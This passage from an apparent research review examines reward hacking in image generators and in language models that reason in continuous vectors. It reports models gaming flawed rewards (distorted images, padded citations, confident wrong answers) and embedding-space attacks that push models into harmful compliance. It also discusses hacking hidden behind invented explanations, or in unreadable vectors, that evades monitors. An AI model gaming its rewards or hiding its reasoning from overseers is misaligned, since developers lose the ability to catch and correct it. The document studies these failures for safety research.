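*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* trained the one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on four different rewards. The first was HPS, from the same family as the reward that Shen and colleagues used. The second came from an object detector, the third from a model that judges whether an image fits its prompt, and the fourth combined HPS with the detector. HPS led to oversaturated colours, and the quality measures collapsed shortly after step 1,200. The detector and the prompt-matching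 model led to simpler scenes built around single objects. All four rewards led to distorted objects, extra limbs or merged bodies.

The reward models did little to discourage such distortions. The researchers assembled 202 pairs of images in which only one image had visible defects. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs and the defective one higher in 94, which is barely better than chance. ImageReward did best among the existing models, with 133 correct, 62 wrong and seven ties. Discrete and continuous generators could both exploit this weakness, because the reward model scores only the finished image.

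In the same work, training also raised Janus-Pro's realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.355 to 0.452 with HPS as the reward, and to 0.576 when the researchers added a second reward that penalizes visible defects. The distortions therefore appeared alongside an average improvement, which can happen when a flawed reward is still partly informative.

These results show that reward hacking in images doesn't require continuous outputs, but not whether discrete outputs slow it down. Janus-Pro began to fail after about 1,200 steps and Wan2.1 within 100 to 1,000, but the two differ in medium, size, reward model and training method, and a step involves a different amount of work in each. Neither experiment trained a discrete and a continuous generator on the same data against the same reward.

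### Language systems that produce images, sound and video

Language systems that generate images can produce discrete or continuous output. Janus-Pro and Emu3 produce discrete image codes, while JanusFlow, a relative of Janus-Pro, combines a language model with flow matching and produces continuous latents. Liu and colleagues list all three, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o, as autoregressive, meaning that they generate in sequence, so you can't tell from that label which kind of output a system has. A language system can also pass a prompt to a separate diffusion model, in which case the findings about diffusion models apply directly.

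Speech generators show that continuous outputs and learning from the reward gradient don't always occur together. The one described earlier produces discrete tokens but learns from the reward gradient through a smooth approximation. Liu and colleagues mention a flow-matching speech generator that has continuous outputs but learns from scores through a policy gradient. The table groups the systems by these two properties.

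| Output | Learns from the reward gradient | Learns from scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Stable Diffusion 1.4: nearly identical images; Wan2.1: still or blurred videos; FLUX with ReFL: less realism | FLUX with DanceGRPO: less realism, glossy surfaces; Stable Diffusion 3.5 without a drift penalty: lower quality or diversity |
| Discrete | Speech generator with a smooth approximation: its developers warn of hacking | Janus-Pro: distorted objects and oversaturated colours; text policies: empty or elaborate wrong answers |

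Reports of hacking, or warnings about it, appear in all four cells. Only the upper row includes a comparison on the same generator, FLUX. To compare the columns of the lower row, one could train the same text or speech generator both ways against the same reward model and have people judge the results at equal reward. The smooth approximation creates its own problem because it may give the reward model mixtures of tokens that never occur in real text or speech.

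Images and text also differ in how easily developers can check a result. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, but most image rewards are imperfect stand-ins for human preference, as *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* points out. If image generators hack their rewards more often than text models do, the lack of reliable checks may be part of the reason. A language model trained on checkable answers for text and on a preference model's scores for images could therefore hack its image reward more, even if both outputs consisted of discrete tokens.

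## Does continuous latent reasoning make reward hacking easier?

Latent reasoning probably adds little to the risk of reward hacking when the reward model scores only the final answer, because that answer is still text. The risk is greater when the reward model takes the latent vectors as input, or when a search adjusts them to raise a reward while the model is answering. In experiments with these two designs, accuracy mostly improved, but in a few cases pursuing the reward made answers worse. None of the experiments trained a latent reasoner and a text reasoner against the same flawed reward, so they can't show which would hack more.

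### Replacing written steps with vectors

*Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on problems including one about a program that had 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. A model that reasons in text writes 3 × 60 = 180, then 0.7 × 180 = 126, then the total, 60 + 180 + 126 = 366. To write each token, it converts its last internal vector, or hidden state, into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks one. Its next input is the embedding of that token, which leaves out whatever else the hidden state contained.

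Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) removed this choice in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their method, Coconut, feeds the hidden state back in as the next input. After a set number of these steps, the model returns to writing text, so it might answer the download problem by passing along three vectors and then writing only "366".

Coconut trains a model first on complete written solutions, then on solutions in which vectors replace the first written step, then the first two, and so on. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so a vector doesn't have to represent 180 or 126 as long as it helps the model predict that text.

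With the small model GPT-2, Coconut solved 97.0% of a set of logic puzzles that require planning, compared with 77.5% for text reasoning. It did worse on school mathematics, with 34.1% against 42.9%. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* and got within a percentage point of all four figures. Hao and colleagues suggest that Coconut does better on the puzzles because one vector can hold several possible next steps, so the model doesn't have to commit to one early.

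Soft Thinking, a later method that *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) uses for comparison, stays closer to the token embeddings than Coconut does. It averages the embeddings, weighting each by its token's probability. In the earlier example with five tokens, a model that gives "dog" at (2, 3) a probability of 60% and "cat" at (3, 3) a probability of 40% would pass on (2.4, 3). This average always lies between the embeddings of real tokens. Coconut's vectors don't have to, and Zhang, Tang and colleagues found them far from the token embeddings in a Llama model.

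The experiments in this section all use research systems built on open models with at most 14 billion parameters. They don't show whether any company uses latent reasoning in its most capable products.

### Rewarding a step that has no probability

A policy gradient requires the probability of each choice being rewarded. Unlike a written token, a Coconut vector has no such probability, because the model calculates the vector from the previous step without choosing among alternatives.

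One solution is to treat the vectors as part of the calculation and apply the policy gradient only to the written answer. If the model receives question x, computes vectors h₁, …, h_K and writes answer y, the update follows

R(x, y) · ∇ log π_φ(y | x, h₁, …, h_K),

where R is the reward and the gradient is with respect to the model's weights φ. The vectors depend smoothly on the weights, so the gradient passes back through them. If the model writes "366" and earns a high reward, the update changes the vectors in whatever way makes "366" more probable. However, the model only tries out different answers in this setup, not different vectors for the same question.

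Adding random noise to each vector gives the model alternatives to try, as Liu and colleagues did for image generators. If the noise ε comes from a bell curve with spread σ, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the original vector is ε/σ². Suppose one number in the vector is 0.50, σ is 0.1 and the noise is +0.05. Then ε/σ² is 5, and with a reward of 0.8 and a step size of 0.001, the number rises by 0.004 to 0.504. Noise that leads to a higher reward moves the number further in the direction of that noise, so over many samples the vector drifts towards higher rewards.

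This estimate is poor when there are many numbers to adjust. Under the idealized formula given earlier for image generators, 15 noisy samples of four vectors with 4,096 numbers each would give a direction about 88 degrees away from the best one. A reward model that reads the vectors can avoid this problem by supplying its gradient.

### Where a false high score can arise

Suppose a latent reasoner wrongly answers 213 to the download problem, as a text reasoner did in the experiments by Li, Li and colleagues.

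If a program sets the reward by comparing the answer with 366, the wrong answer gets no reward. A learned reward model may wrongly reward a confident explanation of why the total is 213, but it would do the same for a text reasoner that wrote the same explanation.

A latent reward model reads the three vectors and estimates the chance that they lead to a correct answer. Its estimate may depend on a direction in the space that has no effect on what the language model writes. Moving the vectors in that direction could raise the score from 0.3 to 0.9 while the answer stayed at 213. A reward model that reads only text would give both versions the same score, because their text is identical.

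In the remaining arrangement, a search changes the vectors for this one question while the model's weights stay fixed. Suppose the reward is the model's confidence, and the model gives 213 a probability of 55% and 366 a probability of 45%. Making either answer 99% probable would raise the reward equally, but 213 starts closer to 99%. This closely resembles an embedding-space attack, except that the search optimizes for a high score instead of a particular reply.

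### When the reward model reads only the answer

Text policies can hack rewards severely without using vectors, as the earlier examples showed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) varies only the accuracy of the reward, training the same policy for 150 steps against an exact check of its work and against several flawed ones. With the exact check, the true reward on new tasks rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. With one flawed check, the measured reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. With another, the measured reward reached 0.974 and the true reward fell to 0.692, as the policy padded its answers with citations.

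The measured rewards come from training tasks and the true rewards from 96 new ones, so the change of tasks may explain part of the gap between them. The fall in true reward is better evidence of reward hacking, and the contrast with the exact check suggests that flaws in the other checks caused the fall. A latent reasoner trained on those checks would face the same flaws.

Latent reasoning could still make reward hacking easier if it helped the policy find such flaws. The vectors would have to influence the answer, and in several systems they barely do. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained four models to reason with five Coconut vectors, then replaced the vectors with those from a different question. They did the same with written reasoning. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

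| Model | Written reasoning: own | Written reasoning: swapped | Vectors: own | Vectors: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

Written reasoning from another question misled the models badly, but the wrong vectors lowered their scores by at most 3.4 points. The models seem to have worked out most answers without using the vectors.

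The same researchers also ran a test similar to an embedding-space attack, in which they shifted the models' reasoning vectors to make the models comply with harmful requests. On Llama 3, this worked 50% of the time when they shifted the embeddings of written reasoning and 5% when they shifted Coconut's vectors. The rates were 58% and zero on Llama 2, and 12% and 10% on Qwen2.5. Both kinds of shift were continuous, so continuity can't explain the difference. The number of positions might explain it, because a written chain of reasoning usually has far more than five tokens and Fort found that control grows in proportion to that number.

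Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model use its vectors. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say*, examined LVR, a model that reasons about pictures in vectors. Removing the vectors from a version given an extra stage of reinforcement learning raised its accuracy slightly, by 0.42 points on one test and 0.33 on another. The researchers' explanation is that the model can also see the picture, and training taught it the shortcut of answering from the picture directly.

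Latent vectors that barely affect the answer offer little to exploit, but a model that ignores them can still exploit a reward in other ways. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained a Coconut model on multiple-choice questions for which option C was correct about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on balanced questions. In another experiment, they trained a model on questions accompanied by passages that hinted at the correct answer. Its accuracy on new questions was nearly 100% with such hints, 13% without them and almost zero when the hints pointed to a wrong answer.

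This shortcut learning resembles reward hacking, because a model could score highly in training by always choosing C, without understanding the questions. Zhang, Tang and colleagues suspect that the vectors encourage it. Errors caused by misleading hints rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used only written reasoning, to almost 100% after the second, which introduced vectors. But the second round also gave the model more time to learn the shortcut, and no model was trained for as long with written reasoning alone. The training was also supervised, so the result may not apply to learning from rewards.

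Latent reasoning also leaves less text for a reward model to score. Tiwari and colleagues' text policy gained much of its reward through style, but a policy that writes only an answer such as "366" has little opportunity to do so. However, the reward model can no longer penalize bad reasoning behind a correct answer.

### When the reward model reads the vectors

In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) built a latent reward model for Huginn-3.5B, a language model that refines its internal vectors over 32 steps before it writes. Huginn starts from random noise, so repeated attempts at the same question can follow different paths. Du and colleagues sampled five attempts at each training question, recorded which answers were correct, and trained the reward model, a small network, to predict from the vectors whether an answer was correct.

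They then used the network to select among new attempts. An attempt with score r has a chance of acceptance of

e^((r − r_max)/β),

where r_max is the highest score among the attempts and β controls how strictly the method selects. Suppose three attempts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. With β = 1, they would make up 41%, 34% and 25% of the accepted attempts. With β = 0.1, the best would make up 88%. As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring attempt survives, and Du and colleagues warn that the method may then exploit the reward model's errors.

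Accuracy improved on all five test sets. It rose from 32.6% to 38.5% on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, and from 27.8% to 29.9% on programming tasks. Taking the most common of several answers, which needs no reward model, reached 33.3% on GSM8K and 28.8% on the programming tasks.

These results are a weak test of reward hacking. The method doesn't change the model's weights or move any vectors. It only chooses among paths that Huginn already produces, which are similar to those in the reward model's training data. A policy in training, or a search that follows the reward gradient, could move to vectors unlike any in that data, as Su and colleagues' video generator did.

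The results on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, also raise doubts about what the reward model had learned. It separated correct from incorrect attempts almost perfectly, yet using it to select attempts raised accuracy only from 51.7% to 53.8%. Perhaps Huginn's answers to any given question were mostly correct or mostly incorrect, which left little to select from. The reward model could then have separated the attempts by recognizing hard questions instead of faulty reasoning. A reward model used for training needs to recognize faulty reasoning, because it compares attempts at the same question.

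A latent reward model doesn't require a latent reasoner. Du and colleagues applied the same method to the hidden states of ordinary text models, and Llama 2 13B's accuracy on SVAMP rose from 52.1% to 79.1%. Developers could therefore expose a reward model to continuous inputs while the policy still reasons in words.

Reading the policy's hidden states may even make a reward model harder to hack. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to favour apologies, which led the policy to apologize constantly until training collapsed. When the paper compared eight hacked responses with eight normal ones, the policy's hidden states were more similar within each group than between the groups. The paper therefore gives the reward model information from these hidden states, so that it relies less on superficial features of the text. This could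 work as long as the hidden states continue to differ between hacked and normal responses. But once they affect the reward, training may change them too, and a sample of 16 responses can't show whether the difference would last.

### When a search changes the vectors during an answer

*Seek in the Dark* introduces LatentSeek, which adjusts a model's hidden states separately for each question. The model first writes a solution. LatentSeek keeps the hidden states that produced the first part of it, typically 20%, converts them back into tokens and has the model write the rest. The same model then grades the solution between −1 and 0. If the grade is too low, LatentSeek changes the hidden states and tries again, usually up to ten times.

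The grader reads only text, although the vectors are continuous. Because the grades are never positive, each update pushes the vectors away from the current tokens, and lower grades push harder. The grade therefore mainly determines how strong each push is and when the search stops, so a false high grade ends the search at a wrong answer.

With self-grading, average accuracy on GSM8K across five models and two wordings of the instructions rose from 67.5% to 80.2%. The grades agreed with the correct answers about 83% of the time. When Li, Li and colleagues replaced the grades with a check against the known answer, accuracy reached 90.2%. Bad grades must account for some of the ten-point difference, but the check also keeps the search going until the answer is right, an advantage no real user could supply.

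They also tried a separate reward model trained to judge mathematical solutions. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with one of the two sets of instructions.

| Model | No search | Learned reward model | Self-grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 65.2% | 61.2% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15.3% | 28.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.4% | 66.6% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 91.1% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 76.8% | 83.7% |

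The average rose by about three points, but Qwen2 7B did four points worse than without search. This could be reward hacking, where the search stopped at wrong answers that the reward model scored highly. It could also be that the reward model rejected correct answers and the search moved on from them. Li, Li and colleagues report accuracy but not the reward model's scores for these runs, so the results fit both explanations. The instructions also required answers in a structured data format, which the reward model may not have learned to judge.

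Searching vectors worked better than searching text in the closest comparison between them. Sampling ten written solutions and keeping the one that the model graded highest averaged 66.7% on GSM8K, compared with 77.2% for LatentSeek with the same instructions. So with a reasonably accurate grader, a more effective search found more correct answers. However, LatentSeek needed only about one update per question on average, which is very little optimization. Accuracy with self-grading levelled off as Li, Li and colleagues allowed more updates, but they don't report the kind of decline that severe hacking would cause.

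Zhang, Tao and colleagues scored the vectors without converting them to text. Their method inserts four vectors between a question about a picture and the answer. It first adjusts them to match the relevant parts of the picture, and then adds random noise in search of a higher reward. The reward depends on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens. Low entropy means the model is confident. If Eₖ is the entropy at vector k and there are K vectors, the reward is

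(1/(K − 1)) Σₖ max(0, Eₖ − Eₖ₊₁).

The reward is meant to make the model more confident from each vector to the next. Entropies of 2.1, 1.4, 0.7 and 0 earn a reward of 0.7. But the formula doesn't penalize a rise in entropy, so entropies of 2.1, 0, 2.1 and 0 earn 1.4, twice as much, even though the model halfway through loses all the confidence it had gained. A strong enough search could exploit this loophole in the formula even if confidence perfectly predicted correctness.

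The full method improved a seven-billion-parameter model on all eight main test sets. On Hull-Bench, which tests whether models misread pictures, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.3%. Matching the vectors to the picture added 0.85 points, and the confidence reward added the other 1.05, or about ten of the 951 questions. The vectors also affected the answers more than LVR's did. Replacing them with vectors from another question lowered accuracy by 5.3 points on Hull-Bench and 7.0 points on a second test. Optimizing vectors during an answer can thus make the model depend on them, which gives errors in the reward more influence over the answer.

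Reward and accuracy showed some signs of diverging. Accuracy on Hull-Bench peaked after 15 steps of reward optimization and then fell. Zhang, Tao and colleagues also tested eleven combinations of noise level and step size. The combination with the highest peak reward, 13.0, had an accuracy of 66.5%, while the most accurate, at 67.9%, had a peak reward of only 11.8. The correlation between peak reward and accuracy is about 0.4 across all eleven, but roughly zero without the one combination in which the reward hardly rose.

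This is weak evidence of hacking. The accuracies differ by less than two points, and every combination did better than the unmodified model. In addition, the method scores a noisy version of the vectors but keeps the updated version, so the vectors that produced the answer may not be the ones that received the peak reward.

The errors that Zhang, Tao and colleagues inspected by hand are more informative. These were questions that the model answered correctly before the confidence reward and incorrectly afterwards. Most were calculations whose exact result was not among the options. The model had initially hedged and picked the closest option, which was often correct, but after the reward it committed to a specific wrong one. The reward had made the model more confident but less accurate, as in the example with 213 and 366.

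Neither method is as powerful as an embedding-space attack, because neither follows the gradient of its reward with respect to the vectors. LatentSeek pushes away from the current tokens, and Zhang, Tao and colleagues rely on random noise. Following the gradient of a latent reward model for many more steps would be a harder test, and its resemblance to embedding-space attacks suggests that false high scores would be easier to find.

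### Reasoning that people can't read

Latent reasoning can make reward hacking harder to notice even if it doesn't make hacking more common. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes explicit hacking, which is visible in a model's written reasoning, from implicit hacking, which the model conceals with a plausible but invented explanation. A person or program that reads the reasoning can catch explicit hacking. When the reasoning consists of vectors, there is no text to read, so hacking that would have been explicit may go unnoticed for longer, and developers may continue training on a flawed reward.

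Written reasoning can also be hard to read, even when the reward model's input is discrete. One of LatentSeek's correct solutions to the download problem begins by proposing to find "the total downloads of downloads", and others start with fragments that aren't words, although all of this text consists of ordinary tokens.

Vectors may also allow new kinds of monitoring. The network that Du and colleagues trained to recognize correct reasoning could flag suspicious answers without anyone interpreting the vectors. Keeping such a monitor out of the reward would be safer, because a policy trained on the monitor's score is rewarded for fooling it.
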